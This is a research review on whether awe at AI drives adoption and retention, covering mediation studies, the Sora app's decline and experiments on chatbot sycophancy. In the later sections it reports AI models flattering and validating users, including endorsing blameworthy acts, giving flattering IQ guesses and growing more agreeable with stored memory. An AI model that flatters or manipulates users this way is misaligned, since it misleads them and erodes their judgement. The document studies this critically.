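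To test their chain, Tully and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of the link between two things runs through a third. With two steps in between, the calculation multiplies three slopes:

indirect effect = (change in magic per correct answer) × (change in awe per point of magic) × (change in receptivity per point of awe)

The slope from literacy to magic in Study 5 was −.13. If the other two slopes were .6 and .4, the indirect effect would be −.13 × .6 × .4, or about −.03. The researchers estimated the actual indirect effect in 10,000 random resamples of their data and got a 95% confidence interval from −.05 to −.02. The interval excludes zero, so the data fit the proposed chain.

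The data would also fit other causal explanations. A man who uses a chatbot every day and is delighted with it might agree on a survey both that AI makes his life easier and that it gives him goosebumps. His enthusiasm would then raise both answers, even if awe had no effect on his use. Using AI may also have caused the awe. A mediation analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because they can all produce the same correlations. To show that awe causes use, researchers would have to raise awe in a randomly chosen group and see whether that group used AI more.

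Even if the proposed causal relationships hold, magic would explain at most about a third of the link in Study 4. The estimated path through magic was between −.03 and −.01, compared with −.10 for the whole link.

The press release for the paper went further than this. In *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, written for the *Journal of Marketing*, Stone lists "Magical Thinking Drives Adoption" as a key finding. "Drives" implies causation, which the mediation analyses can't support.

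### Changing the task and changing the pitch

Two of the experiments did use random assignment. In Study 7, Tully and colleagues had one group consider ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, such as creating a fusion recipe that represents a cultural heritage or writing an opinionated editorial. The other group considered tasks in the same fields that don't seem to need those traits, such as scaling a recipe for six people up to 100 or checking facts and sources for a news outlet.

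For the human tasks, people with lower literacy were again more receptive to AI (B = −.12). For the other tasks, people with higher literacy were more receptive (B = +.08). The theory predicts this reversal, since people don't need to imagine that AI has a sense of culture to believe it can multiply quantities of flour. But the study didn't measure magic or awe, and people who know more about AI may have a better idea of which jobs suit it. Careless answering could also contribute, because people who answer at random would appear more receptive to AI than attentive people on tasks where attentive people prefer a human, and less receptive on tasks where attentive people prefer AI.

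The reversal limits how far the theory applies to chatbots. Much of what people ask chatbots for is factual, like the history of the regiment in the woman's letter. If people think looking up facts requires no human traits, the users who know the most about AI may be the keenest to use it for that task.

The other experiment, in the paper's online appendix, came closer to manipulating awe. The researchers asked 1,032 people how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half first read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music and its "awe-inducing nature", while the other half read about its speed, efficiency and quality.

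The magical description made almost no difference to willingness, raising it by an estimated 0.02 points on a seven-point scale (p = .846, 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.27). Its effect was not detectably different for people with low literacy (p = .382).

This is not strong evidence that awe has no effect. The researchers didn't check whether the magical wording made anyone feel more awe, and a paragraph of advertising copy may not have. No group read a neutral description, so both pitches could have raised willingness equally. Still, this was the paper's only direct attempt to make AI seem more magical, and it didn't make people more willing to use AI than the other pitch did.

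That result fits poorly with Tully and colleagues' suggestion that companies selling to people with low AI literacy may benefit from "promoting an aura of magic around AI". They add that companies should not exploit such customers, and Longoni told The Capitol Forum that the research was "purely descriptive" and not a call to prey on people who know less. The technology companies that contacted Longoni were proud of marketing their products transparently, though Longoni acknowledged that companies with worse intentions would probably not get in touch.

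### Receptivity is not scrutiny

None of the seven studies required participants to catch an error, and people who are more receptive to AI are not necessarily less careful with it. Someone may be happy to let AI write a first draft and then check every line, while someone else avoids AI but believes whatever it says when they do use it.

Study 2 came closest to measuring whether students would check a chatbot's work. Its scale had five options, from not using the chatbot at all to submitting its work as written. The fourth option was to fact-check an assignment the chatbot had completed. But the researchers averaged the answers, so the published results don't show whether students with low literacy were more likely to skip the fact-checking. A student who always chose the fourth option would score as highly receptive while planning to check everything. The study also didn't measure awe,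 so it can't show whether students prone to awe rely more on AI for academic work.

The literacy tests would not identify careful users very well either. They cover training data, deepfakes, privacy and which programming language can control a robot, but neither version has a question about whether a chatbot might invent a fact or a source. The shorter test also treats the statement that AI systems "are programmed using data" as wrong, though it fairly describes how chatbots acquire most of their abilities. Someone could therefore score highly and still copy the invented regimental history without checking it.

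In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether people notice when a chatbot misleads them. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about "dark patterns", meaning deceptive or manipulative techniques that steer people towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. Each participant read 11 pairs of replies to the same request, one manipulative and one neutral, and said whether either felt manipulative.

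In one pair, the manipulative reply gave a very flattering guess at the user's IQ. A participant who rated their own understanding of AI at 1 out of 5 said they "would immediately assume that the AI is right" and that they belonged in the top 1–2%. Another, with a rating of 2, called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact" and dismissed the idea that it could be manipulative. Both accepted a chatbot's claims without checking them, which none of the seven receptivity studies could have detected.

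But self-rated literacy had no consistent link with spotting manipulation across the whole group. A participant who rated themselves 4 missed the flattery and later said it would have influenced them subtly. One who rated themselves 1 recognised a politically slanted answer as manipulation. The ratings also reflect how much people thought they knew, which may differ from what a test would show.

The type of manipulation seemed to matter more. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the excessive flattery, while 31 recognised the unrequested product recommendations. Everyday users would probably notice less, because they don't see a neutral reply beside the manipulative one or have an interviewer asking about manipulation. The participants who believed the flattery illustrate misplaced trust, but nobody measured their awe.

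### Less awe at a machine's art

In five experiments with a total of 1,598 participants, reported in *Less Awe-some Art*, White and Ponce de Leon found that people feel less awe at art when they believe AI made it than when they believe a person did. This is surprising if AI seems most magical when it does something that takes human traits, because a painting or a poem by AI should then inspire a great deal of awe.

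In the first experiment that Petrova (2026) describes in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, visitors to two art museums looked at paintings of people in hardship, such as miners and survivors of natural disasters. AI had generated all the images, but the researchers told half the visitors that an artist called Jamie Kendricks had made them. Visitors who believed AI had made the paintings felt less empathy for the people in them. The second experiment used paintings by human artists and got the same result, so the label, not the quality of the work, made the difference.

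The researchers measured awe from the third experiment on. People felt less awe at poems about love, nature or family when they thought a computer program had written them. In the lobby of an office building, passers-by who thought AI had painted a scene of disaster survivors reported less awe and were less likely to give part of their payment to charity. In the last experiment, the researchers measured the two core features of awe, which are a sense of vastness and a need to adjust existing ideas to take something in. People reported less of both when they believed AI had painted a picture of tsunami survivors.

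In Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*, White says that people who think AI made a work are "not searching for that deeper meaning". Viewers may wonder what a human painter had seen or suffered, but they seem to have less to wonder about when they think a program made the painting.

Many people believe that only humans can be creative, and AI art threatens that belief. According to *Defending humankind* (Millet and colleagues, 2023), people seem to protect the belief by playing down the art's creative value and suppressing their emotional reactions to it. If so, some people respond to an impressive machine by refusing to revise their ideas, which is the opposite of the accommodation that awe involves.

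These findings conflict with those of Tully and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The art experiments compared awe at work attributed to a machine with awe at work attributed to a human, and people can feel less awe at the machine's work and still feel some. Participants were also asked about the painting or poem, not the system behind it. Someone might find a poem rather empty and still be amazed that a computer wrote it. People in Study 7 showed a similar preference for humans, since they were much less receptive to AI for tasks that seemed to need human traits. Tully and colleagues found that this reluctance is weaker among people who know less about AI.

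It would help to know whether seeing AI art changes how people feel about AI. Malecki and colleagues (2025) point out in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* that most earlier research instead examined how people's existing attitudes to AI affect their experience of the art.

The word "AI" can also put off buyers of ordinary products. In experiments published in 2024, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu found that people were less inclined to buy products whose descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. Someone unimpressed by the phrase "AI-powered television" could still be astonished when using a chatbot, but a company can't count on the idea of AI alone to inspire favourable awe.

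### Voice assistants and godlike machines

There is little direct evidence about awe at particular kinds of AI product. Tully and colleagues say that earlier research connected awe to the adoption of virtual assistants, citing a 2023 paper by Kautish and colleagues, but their reference list gives a paper about resistance to telemedicine apps. This may be a slip in the references, but as printed the citation does little to support the claim.

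Two papers describe something close to awe at chatbots, but both propose theories without testing them. *Noosemia* (2025) describes a "wow effect", a moment of surprise when an AI system seems unexpectedly intelligent. It mentions people who felt this while watching OpenAI's Operator agent use a computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought such moments were becoming widespread but said the effect was weaker for him. This would fit the idea that knowing about AI dulls awe, although it is a single remark by an executive about his own company's product.

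Wang and Huang (2025), in *To ask is human, to answer divine*, propose that people compare themselves with a chatbot that seems to know everything, which awakens awe and "God salience", meaning that thoughts of God come readily to mind. In their model, continued use helps people improve themselves but may also leave them feeling like impostors who live off other people's knowledge. If using a chatbot makes people feel like frauds, awe might give them a reason to use it less.

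Wang and Huang present no data, so the idea that users see AI as godlike remains a hypothesis. The replications that found no clear effect of nature awe on supernatural belief are a reason for caution, though they didn't involve chatbots.

### What happens when people learn how AI works

Tully and colleagues warn that teaching people about AI may reduce its appeal, much as learning how a trick works can spoil a magic show. If so, a company that wanted to keep its users in awe would have a reason to explain its product badly. But their studies compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not test the effect of teaching them. The researchers acknowledge that AI literacy is difficult to change in a short time. People who choose to learn about AI may also differ in many ways from those who would learn only if a school or an app made them.

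The effect of teaching people about AI may also depend on the task. Judging by Study 7, it could make them less keen to have AI write an editorial and more keen to have it check facts. Explanations can also make people more content with a system. Tully and colleagues cite research by Tomaino and others in which people were less dissatisfied about being refused a service by an algorithm when they learned what the algorithm was meant to achieve.

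In the press release, Longoni said that people who are familiar with AI focus on its technical limitations and ethical challenges, and that this can slow adoption. But people with higher AI literacy rated AI as more capable in Study 5, and in a separate survey of 202 people they considered it more ethical to use AI for a range of tasks. Any lower enthusiasm for AI was therefore not due to a lower opinion of its capability or ethics. Longoni told Stone that "Education doesn't have to come at the expense of wonder", which is plausible, since an explanation may increase curiosity even as it reduces awe.

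Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested a way of showing users that a language model picks its words partly by chance and so can answer the same question differently each time. Chatbots usually show one answer, which can make the model seem more certain than it is. In the study, 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, saw both a version with one GPT-4 answer and a version with ten answers to the same question side by side. They then rated how much they trusted the model and how human it seemed.

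Seeing ten answers made no significant difference to either rating, though 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The interviews suggest why the display might not reduce trust. Some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the model was reliable, even though a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. One participant thought the varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how knowledgeable the model was, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

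## Striking launches and whether new users stay

Tully and colleagues measured whether people were willing to use AI. A company also needs to attract those people (acquisition) and keep them (retention), but people often use the word "engagement" for both. OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, but fewer than 8% of the people who installed it were still using it 30 days later.

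Suppose two apps each attract a million new users a month, and after 30 days one keeps 8% of them (80,000) while the other keeps 30% (300,000). The first app would need nearly four times as many newcomers to retain the same number. If awe attracts people but doesn't make them stay, a company has to keep astonishing new people to replace those who leave.

### Awe and what people pass on

Many people first hear of an AI product when a friend sends them something it made. Evidence that awe encourages this kind of sharing comes from a study of newspaper articles. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral*, recorded all 6,956 articles on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008. About 20% made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored 2,566 of the articles from 1 to 5 for how much awe they evoked. One high-scoring article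 reported a rare treatment that seemed to have cured a patient of AIDS.

An article one standard deviation above the average for awe was about 30% more likely to make the list, which would raise a typical article's chance from 20% to 26%. (The 30% is given in the paper as a rise in the odds, but the regression coefficient of 0.34 implies a 40% rise in the odds and a 30% rise in the probability.) The estimate allows for how surprising, interesting and useful each article was, and how long it spent in prominent places on the home page. In the same model, practical usefulness had as large an effect as awe, and anger had a slightly larger one, at 34%.

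These are correlations, and the people who scored the articles for awe were not the people who emailed them. Berger and Milkman also described awe as a feeling of "admiration and elevation", which is broader than the usual definition. In their experiments, they varied how amusing or infuriating a story was, so the causal evidence there is about emotions other than awe.

Emailing an article is also very different from installing an app. But when people share AI-generated images and videos, they advertise the product that made them. In *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, Broderick and Bumas point out that every Sora video reposted to TikTok or Instagram was free publicity for Sora.

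### Awe and the wish to make things

Awe may also make people want to create something themselves. In *Inspired to Create*, Rudd, Hildebrand and Vohs report eight experiments on this. In one, 162 visitors to a hiking area in the Swiss Alps could take a bag of ready-made trail mix or make their own from the same ingredients. At the summit, where people reported more awe, 59% made their own, compared with 24% at the foot of the mountain. People at the summit were also more likely to take a brochure about the region (40% versus 25%), which the researchers treated as a sign of openness to learning.

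The pattern also appeared in the laboratory, which matters because people at the top of a mountain differ from people in the car park in more than their awe. After a slideshow of galaxies and waterfalls, 61% of students chose to make a coaster instead of taking a finished one, compared with 45% after a slideshow of puppies and smiling families.

In the experiment with the clearest lesson for AI companies, 300 students looked at an advertisement for a ski resort that showed a towering mountain, a skier in mid-jump or only skis. They then saw an advertisement for the same cake mix with one of two messages. With the message "Create your own cake", students who had seen the mountain rated their interest in buying the mix at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who had seen the skis. With the message to let the mix "do the work for you", the ratings were nearly the same, at 4.7 and 4.6.

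An image generator can fairly be described as doing the work for the user. Rudd and colleagues define creation as something a person takes a direct, active part in, and they explicitly exclude pressing a button on a machine that bakes a pie. Tapping once to turn a holiday photograph into a cartoon is close to pressing that button, but someone who rewrites a prompt twenty times until the picture looks right may well feel they made it. If the cake-mix result carries over, awe would attract people to a generator mainly when the company presents it as a way to create. OpenAI did invite people to "create" with Sora.

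That is a large extrapolation. The awe came from scenery, the participants made their choices soon afterwards, and the researchers did not check whether they wanted to make another coaster the following week. Graziosi and colleagues failed to reproduce other effects of awe, which is a further reason for caution.

### ChatGPT's launch and its image generator

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TechSpot quotes Altman as saying it gained a million users in five days. Fortune (2025) reports that it had 100 million monthly users two months after release, but doesn't say who measured this.

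Early retention was less remarkable. *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* reports a comparison that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in 2023. A month after people downloaded ChatGPT, it was still on 56% of their phones. The median was 42% for generative AI apps and 63% for a group of entertainment, social media, games and education apps, and YouTube's figure was 85%. An app can sit on a phone unopened, so these figures may overstate how many people kept using any of the apps. Still, ChatGPT kept a smaller share of its new users than the typical app in the second group, at a time when talking to a computer in ordinary language was new to most people.

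In late March 2025, OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT, and people flooded social media with pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Outside firms also saw a surge:

- Appfigures estimated 46 million downloads of ChatGPT in March, 28% more than in February, according to TechSpot.
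- Pandey, an analyst at Sensor Tower, reported that downloads rose 216% and weekly users 27% in the week of 31 March, compared with the week before. Subscription revenue in the app grew 19% week over week during the two-week launch.
- Similarweb found that average weekly users had passed 150 million for the first time that year, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025).

Downloads more than tripled while weekly users rose by about a quarter, partly because ChatGPT already had so many users that even a large number of new ones was a small percentage increase. Some of the extra weekly users were probably former users who came back to try the feature.

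Awe is only one possible reason for the surge. Downloads jumped most after OpenAI fully released the feature to people on the free plan. OpenAI had also relaxed some of its limits on what users could depict, according to TechSpot. Many people may simply have wanted a charming picture of their children or a chance to join in with their friends.

None of these figures show whether the newcomers stayed after the craze, and neither does the best-known estimate of ChatGPT's long-term retention. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, by Moore and Moore (2025) of the venture capital firm a16z, cites data from the research firm Yipit showing that 50% of ChatGPT's desktop users were still using it in their twelfth month, against 25% for Gemini. The report came out in December 2025, too early for anyone who had joined for the Ghibli pictures to have reached a twelfth month. It was also too early for the 10 million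 new users that Google's image model Nano Banana brought to Gemini in its first week, according to a Google vice-president.

### The rise and closure of Sora

Sora is a better test because people came to it for one astonishing ability. OpenAI launched the app on 30 September 2025 with a new video model, Sora 2. Users could insert themselves into short videos and scroll through a feed of other people's. OpenAI suggested that Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

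The app reached a million downloads in five days, although it ran only on iPhones and new users needed an invitation. The monthly figures below are Appfigures data from Broderick and Bumas and from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, plus a February figure from *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026), an article in the AI video trade publication RCTV.

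| Month | Estimated downloads |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.7 million (iPhone only) |
| November 2025 | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 3.2 million, or about 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million |

The two December figures come from different reports of Appfigures data. Broderick and Bumas give totals for December that add up to 3.2 million, while Neowin reported that downloads fell 45% to 1.2 million in January, which implies about 2.2 million in December. The release of an Android version in November also hid an earlier decline in iPhone downloads, which fell from 2.7 million in October to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December.

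Falling downloads show that fewer new people were arriving, which would happen to any app after a famous launch. The retention figures are worse. Moore and Moore cite a Sensor Tower estimate that fewer than 8% of users remained at day 30, whereas the top consumer apps keep more than 30%. RCTV gives a figure of 1%, which it attributes to Sensor Tower data that Olivia Moore had shared, but Moore's own article is the safer source. These figures usually count only people who open the app on that particular day, so they miss many who make a video every few weeks.

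Estimates of Sora's total audience also vary. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the app grew to about a million users, then fell to around 500,000. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites a Sensor Tower estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. Both could be right if the smaller numbers count daily or weekly users.

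OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the Sora app (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026), and closed it on 26 April. Broderick and Bumas had already described a pattern in which AI products attract a wave of curiosity, followed by "a tremendous drop-off as normal people get bored". The retention figures fit that pattern, but boredom may not be why OpenAI closed Sora. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to how much computing power the app used. The Decoder reports that Sora cost about a million dollars a day and faced copyright trouble, and that competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to move its computing power to coding and business products.

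RCTV puts Sora's total revenue from purchases at $2.1 million, or about two days' costs at The Decoder's rate. More loyal users would have made more videos and could have increased the losses. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI later planned to bring the app back, which suggests it still thought people wanted it. The closure is therefore little evidence about awe, and the low retention is more useful.

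Even that evidence is limited, because demand for AI video outlasted the excitement about Sora. Bloomberg reports that a Chinese rival, Kling AI, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, before any Sora users had to look for a replacement. Moore and Moore judged that Sora had succeeded as a creative tool but struggled as a social app. People could make videos in Sora, then post and watch them on TikTok, where their friends already were.

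### Why awe should wear off

Habituation is the weakening of a response after repeated exposure to its cause. Awe should be prone to it, because each encounter gives people a chance to close the gap in their understanding. If each use of a chatbot closed half of the remaining gap, about 6% of it would be left after four uses. Half is an arbitrary figure, but awe should fade however slowly people learn, as long as the chatbot stays the same.

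A new capability can exceed users' expectations again. Someone used to ChatGPT's prose could still be astonished in March 2025 when it redrew their wedding photograph. But people also learn to expect progress, and a user who has seen a better model arrive every few months may feel little awe at the next one, even if the improvement is just as large. A company that relied on awe would then need bigger surprises or new users who hadn't seen the earlier ones.

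Awe may fade more slowly than the theory predicts. People return to the same mountains for decades and say that the view still moves them, perhaps because they never fully take it in. A chatbot that nobody completely understands might also continue to inspire some awe. Keltner's diary studies show how often people feel awe, but not whether the same thing keeps causing it.

To measure habituation, researchers would need to record the same person's awe at the same system many times. Rudd and colleagues asked the hikers in the Alps how often they visited, but only as a filler question, and did not report a comparison between regular visitors and newcomers. Their other experiments, the experiments by Griskevicius and colleagues, and the surveys by Tully and colleagues each studied people on a single occasion.

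Data on cohorts, groups of users who joined at the same time, offer indirect evidence of whether new users stay. In an article on what it calls the "Cinderella glass slipper effect", a16z grouped developers by the month they began using particular AI models. About 40% of those who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at its launch in May 2025 were still using it in their fourth month, and the launch group for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at a similar rate. Nearly all of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in September or October soon left.

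Awe alone may not explain this. The launch users met the model when it was most impressive, but so did Sora's first users, and most of them were gone within a month. a16z's explanation is that the launch users had work the model suited especially well, whereas many later arrivals were "explorers" who tried it and moved on. That would also explain Sora's losses if most people who tried it had no regular need for videos. The later developers also arrived when newer models were about to appear, so they had more reason to switch.

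### Usefulness, habit, stored history and price

The woman with her great-grandfather's letter may be amazed by the first translation and feel almost nothing at the twentieth, but if she has a whole box of letters, she will keep using the chatbot. Usefulness alone explains why she returns. If usefulness is what brings users back, retention will depend on how often they need what the product does. RCTV makes this argument about Sora. It considered the videos impressive but thought people needed a new one too rarely to form a habit or justify a regular payment.

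Google's NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents, fits the same explanation, because students and office workers always have more documents to read. Moore and Moore note that it went viral in September 2024 and that its web audience more than doubled in the year to November 2025. But an audience can grow even while many users leave, and Google kept adding features that may have impressed people again.

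Repetition strengthens a habit but should weaken awe. According to the Yipit figures, 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users are active on an average day, compared with 21% for Gemini. The average ChatGPT user is therefore active on about 11 days in 30, and the average Gemini user on about 6. People are unlikely to be awestruck by the same chatbot 11 days a month, so habit and usefulness are more likely reasons for such frequent use.

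People may also stay because a chatbot that has stored their earlier conversations, or has access to their email and calendar, is inconvenient to replace. Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a Chinese-language article about AI apps that closed in 2026, argues that connected accounts quickly make switching harder, but it offers no measurements. Moore and Moore report that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. Stored history could explain this, but so could habit or satisfaction with the product.

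Price seems to affect whether people try a product more than whether they stay. Free access probably helped the image generator spread, but Sora was also free to download and still lost its users. According to Yipit, 68% of ChatGPT's paying subscribers and 57% of Gemini's remained in month twelve, higher rates than for desktop users in general. Paying isn't necessarily why they stayed, since people who subscribe have usually already found a use for the product.

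A company could separate awe from these other influences by randomly giving some users a spectacular new feature and others a dull one that saves about as much time, then asking both groups every week how much awe they felt. If the first group felt more awe but both groups stayed equally long, awe would have little effect on retention. If the first group was more likely to stay at first but the difference disappeared as their awe faded, the company would learn how long the effect lasts.

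## Experiments on chatbot flattery and emotional pressure

A company that wants people to come back could try to astonish them or make them feel good about themselves. Suppose the chatbot that translated the great-grandfather's letter also tells the woman that she has a rare gift for family history and that her guess about the regiment is surely right. She may then skip checking the guess because the flattery has changed how she sees herself, rather than because awe has changed how she sees the chatbot.

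If flattery and awe work independently, flattery should sway even people who think little of the chatbot, and awe should sway people the chatbot never compliments. Researchers have tested flattery far more thoroughly, partly because they can produce it by changing one instruction to a chatbot, then randomly assign people to the flattering version or another one.

### How much more often chatbots take the user's side

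Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal *Science*, measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply for comparison
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, in all of which the forum had found the writer at fault
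- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

In one of the Reddit posts, someone who found no bins in a park left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The person who replied pointed out that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the writer blameless and praised their intention to clean up.

According to the paper's abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The data show that this means 49 percentage points. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates for the advice requests. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 87% of the time on average. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, with the models endorsing users more than twice as often as people did. A 49%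 increase would have raised the rate only from 39% to 58%. The 49 is probably an average over the three sets, since the models endorsed the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned, and they had no human replies to the harmful statements. Even the rates for the advice requests exclude most replies, because those took no clear side. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

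### Quarrels with an approving or disapproving chatbot

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how such agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

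The table shows the differences between ratings after the flattering replies and after the disapproving ones, on scales of about seven points. All the differences were statistically significant.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
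| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People seem harder to sway about their own lives than about an imagined dispute, but the effect in the live chats was still substantial. Flattery also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the conflict (50% did, compared with 75% of those who weren't flattered).

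The second experiment supports the idea that flattery doesn't depend on admiration for the machine. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but flattery affected their judgement of the dispute about as much either way. However, flattery had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. Awe might therefore make flattery more powerful, if people who are amazed by a chatbot also assume it is impartial. The experiments didn't measure awe, so this is a guess.

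The main weakness is that the comparison chatbot was not neutral. In the live chats, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and blame, and people may have disliked the blame more than they liked the approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

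The advantage in intention to return may also depend on tone. It was 0.83 points for replies in the machine-like style, but figures in the preprint imply only about 0.26 points in the warm style, perhaps because people mind criticism less from a friendly adviser. The difference between the styles could be chance, since it was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. If it is real, a company could make its chatbot more critical without losing much goodwill, as long as the chatbot stayed friendly.

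The experiments also don't measure scrutiny directly. The researchers did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, so they can't tell whether flattered people read less carefully or believed what they were glad to hear. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so participants who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken.

Participants' stated intention to return also doesn't show that they would. Shortly after a single conversation in a paid study, they rated how likely they were to use the AI for similar questions in future. Most people who installed Sora presumably meant to keep using it too, but nearly all of them soon stopped.

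### Chatbots that flatter less

Other studies from 2026 include an ordinary chatbot for comparison, which Cheng and colleagues did not. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two flattering versions and an "objective" version with the agreeableness removed. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

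One explanation is that ordinary chatbots already flatter users. When Cheng and colleagues fed their live chats to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users about as often as the deliberately flattering version did.

People rated the objective chatbot lower but did not talk to it any less, averaging 3.6 exchanges per discussion with it and 3.3 with the most flattering version. People may keep using a chatbot they find less pleasant if they have a task to finish.

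People tend to prefer flattery when they can choose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then asked which they would most like to continue talking to. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This fits the idea that flattery appeals to people through how they feel about themselves. Still, 45% preferred one of the other two, and those who picked the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

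*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed users for three weeks and recorded how often they turned to an AI to interpret or evaluate their personal lives. This use rose significantly among people with a flattering AI (p = .03) but not among those with a balanced one (p = .19) or a challenging one (p = .06). However, a direct comparison found practically no difference between the three trends (p = .99), so the study gives no good evidence that flattery caused the rise.

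### Noticing flattery

People can recognise strong flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. But in interviews by Shi and colleagues, only half the participants recognised excessive flattery as manipulative. Perhaps people readily notice when a chatbot flatters them but don't consider it manipulation.

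Users who notice flattery don't always mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts about ChatGPT. Some users complained that its feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position, and those who wanted accuracy trusted it less because it agreed with their corrections even when the corrections were wrong. Others valued the validation, and some used ChatGPT for emotional support. People who write posts about flattery probably feel strongly about it, so the posts don't show how common either reaction is.

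Flattery may also make people put less effort into their own thinking. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a survey of learners, found that those who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic also regulated their own learning less and depended on AI more. Self-regulation is closer to scrutiny than trust is, but a survey can't show which came first, and students who already rely heavily on AI may ask for help in ways that invite agreement.

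### Two weeks of shared history

A chatbot's stored conversations make it inconvenient to replace, and they may also make it more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each.

The researchers, from MIT and Penn State University, then gave five models ten disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, where the forum had blamed the writer each time. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short "memory profile" summarising what the history revealed about the student. GPT-4o classed a reply as sycophantic if it did not say or suggest that the user had done something wrong.

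| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

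Jain and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but they calculated them as percentage points. Adding a memory profile therefore raised the share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user from about three in ten to roughly seven or eight in ten.

The models may have become more agreeable for reasons other than knowing about the user. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could have encouraged agreement by itself. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. In Zewe's MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

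Content did matter for politics. Students rated how closely policy explanations matched their views, and explanations generated from their history matched better only if the model had worked out those views accurately.

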